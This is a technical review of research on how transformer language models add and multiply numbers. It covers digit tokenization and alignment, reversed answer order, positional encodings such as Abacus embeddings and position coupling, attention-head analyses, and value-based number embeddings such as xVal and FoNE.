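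The way the input was tokenized also affected accuracy, even in the reversed runs. Among models that wrote three-digit tokens, the five best with single-digit input averaged 98.9% accuracy, while the five best with three-digit input averaged 85.3%. For models that wrote single digits, the corresponding averages were 100% and 98.6%. Three-digit tokens therefore greatly reduced accuracy only when the model both read and wrote them, as any model with an ordinary three-digit tokenizer must. The reduction probably shrinks with more training, since Llama 3 8B adds three-digit numbers almost perfectly.

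The six-digit addition experiment in *Convergent Evolution* also changed the tokenizer and kept the task the same, but it examined embeddings, not how the models added. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small multiplication model learned an explicit representation of the carry when a space came before each digit of the answer. The model stores the incoming carry at the space and predicts the next digit from that position. Tokens without digits can therefore also affect how a model organises a calculation, by giving it a place to hold an intermediate result.

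## What do the grouping and order of digits cost in accuracy?

Take the sum 1234 + 56789 = 58023. A tokenizer that groups digits from the left turns the three numbers into 123|4, 567|89 and 580|23. One that groups from the right turns them into 1|234, 56|789 and 58|023. The tokens then stand for these amounts:

| Number | Left, first token | Left, second token | Right, first token | Right, second token |
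|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 123 tens | 4 ones | 1 thousand | 234 ones |
| 56789 | 567 hundreds | 89 ones | 56 thousands | 789 ones |
| 58023 | 580 hundreds | 23 ones | 58 thousands | 023 ones |

With right-to-left groups, a model can add 1,234 and 56,789 one pair of tokens at a time. 234 + 789 is 1,023, which gives 023 and a carry of 1, and 1 + 56 + 1 is 58. Left-to-right groups split the same numbers into 123|4 and 567|89, and adding 123 to 567 doesn't help because 123 is in tens and 567 is in hundreds. To get 580, the first token of the answer, the model has to break 123 into 12 hundreds and 3 tens, join the 3 to the 4 to make 34, add 34 to 89 to find the carry, and then add 12 + 567 + 1.

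When digits are grouped in threes from the left, the groups in two numbers line up only if the numbers have the same digit count or their digit counts differ by a multiple of three. With single-digit tokens, the model never has to split a token, but it still has to work out which digits belong in the same column.

### Commas in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Singh and Strouse measured how digit grouping affects accuracy in OpenAI's 2023 models, using commas to force right-to-left groups. They gave each model 90 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, each after eight solved examples in the same format. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 got 75.6% right without commas and 97.8% with them. GPT-4 went from 84.4% to 98.9%.

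The extra tokens from commas don't explain this gain. The prompts padded with spaces had up to 240 tokens, almost as many as the 247 with commas. Separators at the left-to-right boundaries, as in 830,208,0, often lowered accuracy, and the model sometimes "corrected" these odd-looking numbers by adding zeros at the end.

To examine the errors, Singh and Strouse wrote 1,300 new addition problems, controlling the lengths of the two numbers and the answer. In 900 of them, the answer was as long as the longer number, and GPT-3.5 got only 56 wrong without commas. In the other 400, a final carry made the answer one digit longer than either number, and accuracy fell to 8.25%.

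That gap accounts for nearly all of the original loss of accuracy. With random numbers of seven to nine digits, the answer is longer than both numbers about 23% of the time. Weighting the two accuracy rates accordingly gives 74%, close to the 75.6% that GPT-3.5 scored.

The misalignment that lowered accuracy was between the answer and the addends, rather than between the two addends. In the example at the start of this section, the addends are misaligned with each other, but the answer, 58023, is no longer than 56789, so it is the kind of problem that GPT-3.5 usually got right. In 600 of the 900 easier problems, the addends had different lengths and were therefore misaligned. Even if all 56 errors fell among those 600, the model got more than 90% of them right.

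### The fourth digit

When the answer was longer, GPT-3.5 always got the first three digits right, and every wrong answer had the wrong fourth digit, apart from a few invalid answers. Later digits were wrong only some of the time.

The problem 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 suggests why. Its numbers are tokenized as 830|208|0, 352|945|6 and 118|315|36. The first groups add up to 1,182, and a carry from the second groups makes that 1,183. Four digits don't fit in one token, so the answer's first token is 118, and the fourth digit, 3, starts the next token, followed by two digits from the sum of the second groups.

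A missed carry would make the fourth digit wrong by one. Errors of one were slightly more common than others, but error sizes were spread fairly evenly, so GPT-3.5 seems to have produced the digit almost at random. A model that chose the fourth digit at random and got everything else right would score 10%, close to GPT-3.5's 8.25%.

Singh and Strouse take the regularity as evidence that the model follows a systematic but flawed procedure instead of loosely matching the problem to similar ones in its training text. The number of carries had no clear effect on accuracy, which also suggests that the difficulty lies in the tokens. Most of the remaining errors, with or without commas, were off by one in the last digit of a token, where a carry from the next token arrives. Llama 3 also has trouble at this position.

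When the solved examples showed the model how to copy each addition problem with commas before answering, its accuracy came close to that for problems written with commas from the start. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less, so the model evidently had to read the numbers in aligned groups as well as write them.

The gap was just as large in two later versions of GPT-3.5, but much smaller in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 than in the March version. It grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse suspect that larger models are better at overcoming awkward tokens and that Turbo was smaller than GPT-4. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, so this is a guess.

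All of these effects come from changes to the input. Commas helped the model carry out a procedure it already had, and the regular errors are a clue to what that procedure is. Left-to-right training text may well have shaped it, but only retraining could confirm that.

### Training on single digits or on groups

In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 0.9 billion parameters from scratch on numbers of up to eight digits. Each model learned one task: adding whole numbers, adding decimals or multiplying whole numbers. The tokens held one, two or three digits, and the groups always lined up by place value. Single-digit tokens gave the best accuracy on all three tasks, and three-digit tokens did poorly. Single-digit tokens were also much more accurate on numbers longer than any in training.

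The groups were aligned, so misalignment can't explain the lower accuracy. Large groups themselves reduce accuracy, at least in models trained from random weights on arithmetic alone.

In *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) treated the same choice as one between number bases. Aligned three-digit tokens are the digits of base 1,000, and two-digit tokens are those of base 100. They trained Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on between 8,192 and 524,288 problems with numbers of up to ten digits. When trained from random weights, models using base 10 needed less data than those using base 100 or base 1,000 to reach the same performance in both addition and multiplication.

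Their explanation is that each base-10 token occurs at least ten times as often as a token in the larger bases. The number of combinations may matter even more. There are 100 possible pairs of single digits, but a million possible pairs of three-digit groups. Even the largest training set could contain little more than half of those pairs at any one position, so the model had to learn that 347 consists of a 3, a 4 and a 7, or find some other way to generalise.

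This would also explain why pretraining helps. When Zhou, Wang and colleagues started from Pythia's pretrained weights, the three bases performed about equally well at addition. Pythia had already learned the kind of structure that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in its number tokens, so it didn't have to learn everything from the sums. Base 10 still did better at multiplication, but those models almost never got a whole product right, so the comparison is based on how similar the wrong answers were to the correct ones.

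The studies differ on whether increasing model size helps with larger digit groups. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, with models from 0.1 to 3 billion parameters, those using larger groups improved with size but never beat single digits. Zhou, Wang and colleagues found that the advantage of base 10 did not shrink as models grew. The amount of data may be the reason, since a larger model helps little if most of the pairs are missing from its training data. Yang and colleagues describe a training set of a million problems as small, and that is nearly twice the largest one in the Pythia experiments. Zhou, Wang and colleagues also warn that they did not tune every configuration separately and that training sometimes collapsed.

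They also disagree about longer numbers. A pretrained Pythia model with base-1,000 tokens, fine-tuned on numbers of up to ten digits, got 90% of sums right when one number had eleven digits and the other at most eight. Eleven digits take four tokens, just as ten do, so the fine-tuning data had included numbers of that token length. Once a number needed a fifth token, accuracy fell to zero. For 8172938472837 + 494, the model dropped the last group and added 494 to the rest, giving 8172938966. With base-10 tokens, the model already failed at eleven digits, answering 8318686351 for 83186863480 + 3. Large groups therefore let this model handle slightly longer numbers than those it was fine-tuned on, while Yang and colleagues, who trained from scratch, found no such advantage.

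In more recent experiments, single-digit tokens mostly do better. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) trained small models from scratch on text, comparisons and one-step calculations, with 30 million examples of each number task. Splitting numbers into single digits consistently beat ordinary subword tokenization, though it also used the most tokens. Baeumel and colleagues' small addition models likewise did worst when they both read and wrote three-digit tokens. Neither study trained a model close to commercial size.

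Companies still have good reason to group digits, because a twenty-digit number takes seven tokens in groups of up to three digits instead of twenty tokens as single digits, which makes it cheaper to read and write. Zhou, Wang and colleagues suggest that a company might accept slower learning in exchange for this saving, since it pays for training once but for every answer afterwards.

### Writing the answer backwards

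Models that read each digit as a separate token still have to write the hardest digit of an answer first. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, avoided this by reversing the answer's digits, so that 128 + 367 = 495 became 128 + 367 = 594. They trained a network of 10.6 million parameters from random weights on three-digit addition. It reached 100% accuracy only with reversed answers, which also let it learn from far fewer examples.

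They argue that reversal gives the model a simpler function to learn, because each digit of a reversed answer depends only on one column and a carry. The model can work out the carry from the digit it has just written. If that digit is smaller than the sum of the two digits in its column, there was a carry. In 347 + 258, for example, the units digits add up to 15 and the model writes 5, so there was a carry.

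Yang and colleagues doubt that reversing the answer helps mainly by making its first digit easier to predict. They trained 0.1-billion-parameter models on numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on longer ones. On ten-digit addition, the model trained with answers in normal order scored 32%, and the one trained with reversed answers scored 80%. But padding the numbers with zeros to equal length, without reversing anything, helped about as much. Padding lines up the columns but doesn't make the first digit easier to predict, so they conclude that reversal mainly helps with alignment.

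The original comparison doesn't settle this, because Lee and colleagues reversed the digits and also put dollar signs around only the reversed problems. They had found that the dollar sign could replace zero padding. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) ran a cleaner test on three-digit addition, with the numbers padded in every format, and the reversed format still needed fewer examples than the normal one. Reversal therefore seems both to make addition easier to learn at a given length and to help with alignment when the numbers get longer. Foreseeing the carry probably matters less after long training, since a carry rarely travels through several columns.

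The same paper also tested a method that kept the normal order but hid the earlier digits of the answer during training, so that the model had to predict every digit from the problem alone. This worked slightly worse than reversal but better than ordinary training, possibly because the leading digits give clues about the later ones, and a model that learns to rely on these clues gets less practice at adding.

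*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that, unlike children, who learn to add from the units upwards, small transformers mastered the higher digits before the lower ones, whether or not the answer was reversed. This finding concerns the order in which the skills appear during training, and the finished model may still use the carries from right to left.

### Changing the digits of a trained model

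If single digits and reversed answers are better, it might seem worth switching an existing model to them. Yang and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, whose tokenizer uses left-to-right groups of three. They fine-tuned it on number tasks in its original format and in altered ones, then measured how many additions it got exactly right:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Whole numbers, 1–4 digits | Whole numbers, 5–8 digits | Decimals, 1–4 digits | Decimals, 5–8 digits |
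|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 95% | 38% | 90% | 47% |
| Fine-tuned, original tokens | 95% | 65% | 96% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned, single digits | 93% | 59% | 33% | 30% |
| Fine-tuned, single digits, whole-number parts reversed | 40% | 20% | 35% | 30% |

The format that was best for new models was worse for this one, and also reversing the digits ruined accuracy even on short sums. Lee and colleagues likewise found that reversed answers could lower the accuracy of models pretrained on normal ones. A pretrained model's weights depend on the tokens it learned from. Practice alone, with the same misaligned tokens, raised accuracy on the longer sums from 38% to 65% (second row), so some of the original errors came from lack of practice.

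Dietz and Klakow (2025) also encountered the effects of left-to-right grouping in *IGC*. They inserted a small calculator module after an early layer of the same Llama model and trained the module to read the two numbers from the hidden states. The module had serious trouble with digit slots numbered from the right, as in written addition. With slots numbered from the left, the complete system reached 98 to 99% accuracy on arithmetic with numbers of up to five digits. The first digit of a long number is always at the start of its first token, but the position of the units digit depends on the number's length.

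### What is left of the cost in current models

Some models still group digits from left to right, apparently including Claude Fable 5.1, so their input still contains the misalignment. GPT-4 Turbo, the newest model Singh and Strouse tested, had to give the sum immediately, but current frontier models can write out intermediate steps first, and many can also run code.

A model that passes 8302080 + 3529456 to a calculator only has to copy the digits, so the groups don't need to line up. A model that works out the sum in writing can separate the digits or add commas, much as GPT-3.5 did when examples showed it how. Either way, the grouping should reduce accuracy only slightly on ordinary sums. This is an inference from how these methods work, and testing it would require repeating the comma experiment on current models, with and without reasoning and tools.

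Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to write out each calculation in steps, following explicit rules. On six-digit decimals, this raised accuracy from 79% to 100% but took about 17 times as long as answering directly. When dividing six-digit numbers, the model still found the correct remainder only 67% of the time, up from 8%. Within a limit of 2,000 tokens, it could add whole numbers of up to 20 digits but decimals of only up to six digits.

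The old accuracy penalty is most likely to remain when a model answers without working through the calculation, for example when it gives a total in the middle of a paragraph, or when a small model must reply quickly without a calculator.

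## How does a model know a digit's place value?

In 347 + 258, the 3 stands for three hundred because two more digits follow it. A model that processes text from left to right doesn't yet have those digits as input when it processes the 3. The number could still be 3, 34 or 347, so the hidden state at that token can't contain the digit's place value. The model can compute it only at a later token, such as the plus sign, by counting back from the end of the number.

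Standard positional encodings represent a token's position from the start of the text or the distance between two tokens, and neither gives a digit's place value directly. With one token per digit, the hundreds digits in 347 + 258 = 605 are at positions 0, 4 and 8. The distance between matching digits in neighbouring numbers is the length of the second number plus one, so it is 4 here but 41 for forty-digit numbers. To use this rule for the answer, a model has to compute the answer's length before writing it.

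If all the sums in training have the same length, a model can learn a shortcut instead of learning place value. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, give the example of three-digit addition, where the model can add the digits at positions 1 and 5. This shortcut fails on four-digit sums, where position 5 holds the plus sign. Researchers therefore test positional encodings for length generalization, by training models on short numbers and testing them on longer ones.

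### Ordinary encodings on longer numbers

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained models with 107 million parameters from random weights on ten tasks, including addition with single-digit tokens. For most tasks, the training examples had lengths of up to 20 and the test examples up to 40. They compared five options:

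- the sinusoidal encoding
- rotary encoding
- ALiBi, which lowers an attention score in proportion to distance
- T5's relative bias, which adds a learned number for each distance and uses the same number for all distances above a threshold
- no positional encoding

On examples as long as those in training, nearly all the models did almost perfectly. On longer examples, the models with T5's bias or no positional encoding ranked best on average, ALiBi came in the middle, and rotary and sinusoidal encodings did poorly. Longer examples contain distances, and therefore rotations, that a model with rotary encoding was not trained on.

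Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that the first layer of a model without positional encoding can recover each token's position because of the causal mask. For example, an attention head can average over all tokens so far. If only the first token carries a mark, the average at position $t$ is $1/t$. This is a weak signal for exact positions, because the average differs by 0.17 between positions 2 and 3 but by only 0.0004 between positions 50 and 51.

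*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) corrects part of the ranking. In the 2023 comparison, the absolute encoding was at a disadvantage because its later positions never occurred in training. When training covers all positions, absolute encodings do better than no positional encoding on a variety of tasks.

That correction doesn't make absolute encodings work for long addition. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) trained models with learned position vectors, using random starting positions so that every vector got some training. Neither these models nor models without positional encoding could add numbers much longer than those in training. A 12-layer model with rotary encoding, trained on numbers of up to 40 digits, also failed as soon as the numbers got longer. The winner of the 2023 ranking therefore still handled long addition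 poorly.

Relative encodings can also hinder learning at the lengths a model is trained on. *Shattered Compositionality* replaced absolute positions with rotary encoding or T5's relative bias in models trained to add four numbers. The models again learned the higher digits first, but they still hadn't learned the units digit after more than two million training steps.

### Giving matching digits the same index

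A person adding on paper first lines up the columns. In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues marked each digit's column with a letter, so that 347 + 258 = 605 became a0b3c4d7 + a0b2c5d8 = a0b6c0d5. This helped, but it doubled the length of the text, and the model had to write the letters as well as the digits. In Cho and colleagues' version of the experiment, models trained with these letters could add numbers of at most 50 digits.

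Two methods from May 2024 put the same information into the positional encoding instead. The table shows the index that each digit of 347 + 258 = 605 receives:

| Encoding | 3, 4, 7 | 2, 5, 8 | 6, 0, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 0, 1, 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 8, 9, 10 |
| Abacus embeddings | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Position coupling, starting at 6 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 7, 8 |
| Random tags | no index | no index | no index |

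McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) introduced Abacus embeddings in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. They write every number with its units digit first, so 347 + 258 = 605 becomes 743 + 852 = 506, and count digits from the start of each number. The units digit therefore always gets index 1, and symbols such as the plus sign get 0. The model learns a vector for each index and adds it to the digit's embedding.

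If the count always started at 1, training on 20-digit numbers would barely train the vectors for the 21st digit and beyond. McLeish and colleagues therefore start the count at a random index from 1 to 100 in each training batch, using the same start for every number in the batch. A 20-digit number can then reach index 119, and the sum of two such numbers can reach 120. In testing, the count always starts at 1.

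The 16-layer models were trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and tested on longer numbers of up to 100 digits. A standard network got 92.9% of the sums right. A network that applied the same layers repeatedly and fed the input back in at each layer got 99.1% right. Some models could add 120-digit numbers, which is about the limit of the position indices used in training.

In a sorting task, Abacus embeddings did better than FIRE, a learned encoding of relative distance, when the numbers got longer, but worse when the lists got longer. The models were trained on lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each, then tested on 30-digit numbers or 30-item lists. Abacus scored 68.6% on the longer numbers and FIRE scored 55.3%. On the longer lists, Abacus scored 9.7% and FIRE 21.4%. A place-value index helps a model compare two numbers but doesn't help it find the twenty-fifth number in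 a list.

Position coupling works almost the same way, but it keeps the two addends in normal order and reverses only the answer. It also pads the numbers with zeros, so 347 + 258 = 605 becomes 347 + 258 = 5060. The starting index changes at random during training here too. If it is 6, the extra zero gets index 5, and the plus and equals signs get 9.

Cho and colleagues trained one-layer models to add numbers of up to 30 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 200 digits. The median accuracy of eight runs stayed above 95% at every length. Training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70-digit sums, and up to 160 digits for 500-digit sums. The same indices also helped rotary encoding. With coupled positions and randomly scaled rotation angles, a 12-layer model trained on up to 40 digits generalized much better, to numbers of up to 100 digits.

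Adding more than two numbers is also difficult, because a place-value index alone doesn't show which number a digit belongs to. Cho and colleagues' follow-up, *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), gives each token two indices. In 057 + 048 + 096, the first index is 5 for all three units digits, and the second index is 2 for every digit in the first number, 3 in the second and 4 in the third.

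### Handing over the alignment or learning it

With Abacus embeddings and position coupling, a program outside the network works out which digits belong in the same column. The high accuracy on long sums therefore shows that a model can learn to add columns that are already marked, but not that it has learned to find them.

Shen and colleagues removed the position vectors from a small GPT-2 and replaced part of each token's embedding with random numbers, redrawn for every pass through the data and for testing. These random tags let the model distinguish the two 5s in 5,051, but contain no information about which comes first or what either is worth. The model has to learn this from the order in which it reads the tokens.

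Shen and colleagues trained models on numbers of up to ten digits and had them write out the sum of each column before the answer. With ordinary position vectors, accuracy fell from 100% on ten-digit numbers to 0% on eleven-digit ones. The random tags did about as well as another of their methods, which rewrote the remaining digits at every step and scored 96% on twelve digits and 55% on thirteen. That is far short of the 100 or 200 digits that later methods reached, but the comparison is uneven because Shen and colleagues used 120,000 examples, while McLeish and colleagues used 20 million.

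More recent methods are designed to learn the alignment without ready-made indices. *Position as Probability* (2025) argues that accuracy with hand-made cues collapses once the pattern of the cues changes. Its model learns to update a probability distribution over positions for each token, so a digit can be assigned partly to one position and partly to another. *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contexualized Equivariant Positional Encoding* (2025) makes the positional encoding depend on the context. It argues that most encodings for language assume that distant words matter less, whereas a digit's importance in arithmetic doesn't depend on its distance from the answer.

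### What attention heads do with the index

Cho and colleagues examined a model with one layer and two attention heads, trained with coupled positions on numbers of up to five digits. They averaged its attention over 10,000 six-digit sums and found a separate job for each head. In 347 + 258, the model has already written 5 and 0 when it has to write the 6:

1. The first head attends to the 3 and the 2, the digits in the column that the model is about to write. Their sum is 5.
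2. The second head attends to the 4, the 5 and the 0 that the model has just written. Since 0 is less than 4 + 5, there was a carry, and the 5 becomes 6.

This is direct evidence that the model aligns digits by place value, though it comes from attention patterns and not from a causal intervention. The patterns closely match a network that Cho and colleagues had constructed by hand for a proof. With coupled positions and an embedding of length $d$, one layer with two heads is enough to add numbers with as many as

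$$2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2\rfloor}-2$$

digits, which is 4,094 for $d=41$. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. A one-layer model without positional encoding can't distinguish 347 + 258 = from 743 + 852 =, and Cho and colleagues calculated that it could get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums right.

Similar heads appear in models that add numbers of a fixed length. Quirke and Barez (2024) found that the three heads of a one-layer model trained on five-digit addition handled separate parts of the task, such as adding digits and detecting carries. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), the heads of a model trained on five-digit sums step through the digits of both numbers from left to right. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) reports a staircase pattern in multiplication, with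 heads one token apart. When the answers were reversed, the staircase ran from right to left, and one head mostly attended to answer digits the model had already written, much like the second head in Cho and colleagues' model.

Place-value alignment is not unique to models with special indices. Baeumel and colleagues found neurons specific to the units, tens and hundreds in pretrained models. Coupled positions most likely let an attention head find digits with the same index at any length, whereas an ordinary model learns distances that suit only the lengths in its training data. The two kinds of model may well use the same algorithm on short sums, and the attention patterns don't show otherwise.

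McLeish and colleagues evaluated Abacus embeddings by measuring accuracy, not attention or hidden states. A useful test of whether a model relies on the position indices would be to give it 347 + 258 and raise the indices of 258 by one place without changing its digits. If the model relies on the indices, it should then add 347 and 2,580.

Kazemnejad and colleagues examined attention on addition problems, using models that wrote out intermediate steps. Models with T5's bias or no positional encoding attended to both nearby and distant tokens, those with ALiBi strongly favoured nearby ones, and those with rotary or sinusoidal encodings spread their attention more evenly. These results show how far back the heads attend, but not whether they find the matching digits.

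### When the right index isn't enough

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls positional encoding the main cause of failure on numbers longer than those in training. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, gives reason to doubt that the encoding is the only cause. Shintani trained very small one-layer networks on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written like 49+07=056, then tested them on the same sums with an extra leading zero in each number, as in 049+007=0056.

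Three of the encodings are simplified versions of published ones. The third comes from *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024), which gives the same position vector to any pairs of positions that play the same role in a sum. Averaged over five runs, the models got this share of sums right:

| Encoding | Trained layout | Extra zero |
|---|---|---|
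| Learned absolute | 92.0% | 0.1% |
| Learned absolute, trained on both layouts | 58.9% | 44.3% |
| Based on position coupling | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Based on Abacus embeddings | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| Based on symmetry | 74.8% | 0.0% |
| None | 9.4% | 0.1% |

The encodings based on coupling and symmetry helped the models predict individual characters, but whole answers were still wrong. Only training on both layouts helped substantially. The original methods succeeded when training included many number lengths, so their models had seen the layout change. For that reason, and because Shintani's networks were tiny and the encodings simplified, the result doesn't refute those methods. But it suggests that shared indices work only in combination with varied training data.

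Shintani also found that a model can identify the right column and still apply the wrong rule to it. In sums of two-digit numbers, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if the tens produce a carry and 0 otherwise. Networks with coupled positions, trained on both layouts, also applied this rule to sums of three-digit numbers. For 241 + 320 = 561, such a network favours 0 for the hundreds because no carry arrives from the tens. Adding targeted training examples reversed this preference, while repeating the same number of old examples did not. Even after the targeted training, the networks got no more than 4.5% of the three-digit sums right, because they often got the lower digits wrong.

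### Numbers in ordinary text

Shen and colleagues tested whether addition learned from bare sums carries over to sentences. They trained small GPT-2 networks from random weights on invented dialogues in which a student asks a teacher to add two numbers. The dialogues contained few sums with four or five digits, so they added a second set of bare sums with plenty of them. Accuracy on five-digit sums was:

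| Encoding | In dialogue, trained on dialogue only | In dialogue, with bare sums added | As bare sums, same models as previous column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | 13% | 12% | 98% |
| None | 11% | 99% | 1% |
| Random tags | 7% | 86% | 100% |

The model with ordinary position vectors learned five-digit addition but could hardly use it in dialogue, where the numbers appeared at different positions. Adding random spaces to the bare sums raised its accuracy in dialogue from 12% to 82%, without any change to the encoding. The model without positional encoding had the opposite problem. Only random tags worked well in both settings, but the dialogues were of a few fixed kinds and much more uniform than ordinary text.

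McLeish and colleagues combined Abacus embeddings with rotary encoding, which most open language models use, and found that models with both add long numbers better than models with rotary encoding alone. They did not train these models on any natural language. Cho and colleagues also worked only on tasks whose structure they knew in advance.

These experiments avoid a problem that arises in ordinary text, where people write the highest digit first. If Abacus counted from that digit, the thousands digit of 1234 and the tens digit of 56 would both get index 1. A program could count from the end of each number in the prompt, but not for an answer that the model is still writing. Cho and colleagues avoid this by padding every answer to a known length, which a general language model can't do for prices and dates in the middle of a paragraph.

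Leaving out positional encoding is easier to apply to ordinary text. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reports that a model with 1.1 billion parameters and no positional encoding predicts text about as well as one with rotary encoding, up to the trained length of 2,048 tokens. On longer texts, its predictions get worse but are still better than those of the rotary model. The choice of encoding may also matter less for arithmetic after pretraining. Kazemnejad and colleagues pretrained three models of about a billion parameters on code, with ALiBi, rotary encoding or none, and then fine-tuned them on their original tasks. In these preliminary tests, all three performed identically, probably because pretraining on 1,024-token texts had already covered every distance the tasks required.

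Large commercial models still misalign columns when adding. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and write only the answer. They counted an error as a misalignment if at least the first six digits of the answer matched the sum that results from shifting one number sideways. For example, an answer to 555,555 + 123,456 that begins with 567900 is a misalignment, because 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Most mistakes by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignments, while Claude Opus 4.1 more often made carrying errors.

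Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 usually shifted a number by one digit, while GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 usually shifted it by three. Bie and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenization, since one digit is a whole token in Gemma and three digits are a whole token in GPT-4o. Both kinds of model therefore seem to shift the number by one token. GPT-5 was also more accurate when a number's length was a multiple of three digits, so that the last group was full. This evidence comes from the models' answers, so it can't show which attention heads, if any, attended to the wrong token.

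## What changes when a number's value is built into its input vector?

In the schemes described so far, the model receives digits or groups of digits and has to learn their values. A program could instead find a number such as 347 in the text, compute a vector from its value, and give the network that vector as a single token. Digits then no longer need to be grouped or aligned, but someone has to choose how to turn values into vectors, and the network has to produce numbers in a form that the program can convert back into digits.

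### One vector, scaled

*xVal* (2023) uses the simplest method. It multiplies a single learned vector $u$, shared by all numbers, by the number's value, so 347 becomes $347u$. An output layer computes a number from the hidden state. Because the vector changes smoothly with the number, the method suits measurements, and on two scientific datasets it interpolated better than the other encodings tested.

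xVal doesn't suit exact arithmetic. Transformers repeatedly rescale hidden states to a standard size, which on its own would turn $347u$ and $694u$ into the same vector. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) explains that xVal therefore has to scale all its inputs to between −5 and 5. If the largest number is 999,999, neighbouring whole numbers are then 0.000005 apart.

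### Encoding 347 as three angles

The group that found periodic features in GPT-2-XL built them into the input directly. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, short for Fourier Number Embedding, give each digit a cosine and a sine:

$$\phi(x,T)=\Big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi x}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi x}{T}\Big),\qquad T=10,\ 100,\ 1000,\dots$$

Decimals need shorter periods as well, so 4.17 uses 0.1, 1 and 10. For 347, three periods are enough:

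| Period | Turns | Angle | Cosine and sine | Angle ÷ 360° × period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.7 | 252° | −0.309, −0.951 | 7 |
| 100 | 3.47 | 169.2° | −0.982, 0.187 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 0.347 | 124.9° | −0.572, 0.820 | 347 |

The last column gives the digits. The units digit is 7, the tens digit is (47 − 7)/10 = 4, and the hundreds digit is (347 − 47)/100 = 3. The program puts the six cosines and sines at the start of a vector, fills the rest with zeros, and adds the result to a learned embedding that marks the token as a number. The information is in the ratio between cosine and sine, so rescaling doesn't destroy it.

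The output encodes numbers differently from the input. The program takes the last hidden state two entries at a time, compares each pair with ten points on a circle (0° for the digit 0, 36° for 1, 72° for 2 and so on), and picks the digit whose point matches best. To write 347, the network must point the tens pair towards 144°, the angle for 4. If it copied the input's 169.2°, the program would pick 5 and print 357. The network therefore has to convert the input's smooth period-100 circle, the kind Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J, into separate digit circles in the output, the kind Levy and Geva probed for.

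Addition shows what this conversion involves. For 347 + 258, the period-100 angles of 169.2° and 208.8° add up to 378°, which is the same angle as 18°, so the sum ends in 05, as in the Clock algorithm. But 18° is exactly halfway between the output's points for 0 and 1, so the network also needs the units pair to write the tens digit 0 in 605.

### How much data the code saves

Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from random weights on one arithmetic task at a time. Building values into the input vectors mainly reduced the amount of training data needed. In decimal addition with up to six digits, a 38-million-parameter model with these vectors reached 99% accuracy after 6,400 examples, while models with single-digit tokens or Llama 3.2's digit groups needed 409,600. With only 3,200 examples, it outperformed a pretrained one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the task. A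 one-layer model with 8.3 million parameters reached 97%, though with 200,000 examples.

When a number's value is built into its input vector, each number takes one token, which makes training faster. An epoch of training on decimal addition took 3 minutes 18 seconds, compared with 11 minutes 48 seconds when each digit was a separate token. The numbers in a typical table from a question-answering dataset took 149 tokens instead of 330.

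With enough data, the model with single-digit tokens also got 99.85% of decimal additions right, so for addition the code mostly reduces the data needed to learn it. Accuracy differed more in multiplication, where FoNE scored 98.56% on products of up to eight digits, compared with 81.21% for single-digit tokens and 8.05% for Llama's digit groups.

Two variations help explain the gain. Adding circles based on periods of 2 and 5, which pretrained models also have, made almost no difference. Replacing the periods based on 10 with ones based on 5 reduced accuracy in decimal addition to 1.5%, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to confusion between digits such as 2 and 7.

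The other variation gave each digit one entry in the vector, so that 567 became [5, 6, 7]. Its best result on decimal addition was 99.3% after 100 passes through the data, while FoNE did better after six. Having all the digits in one vector is evidently enough for high accuracy, and the circles speed up learning. But rescaling also makes [8, 8, 8] and [9, 9, 9] nearly identical, which puts this variation at a disadvantage. Giving each digit ten entries, with a 1 in the entry for its value and zeros elsewhere, would have been a fairer test of whether circles matter.

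### Multiplication and binary numbers

Adding the angles for two numbers gives the code for their sum, but no comparable shortcut gives the code for their product. For example, the angles for 7 and 8 add up to the angle for 5, the last digit of 15, but their product is 56, which ends in 6. Kreitner and colleagues argue that to multiply, a network has to recover the digits from the angles, multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other, carry, and convert the result back into angles.

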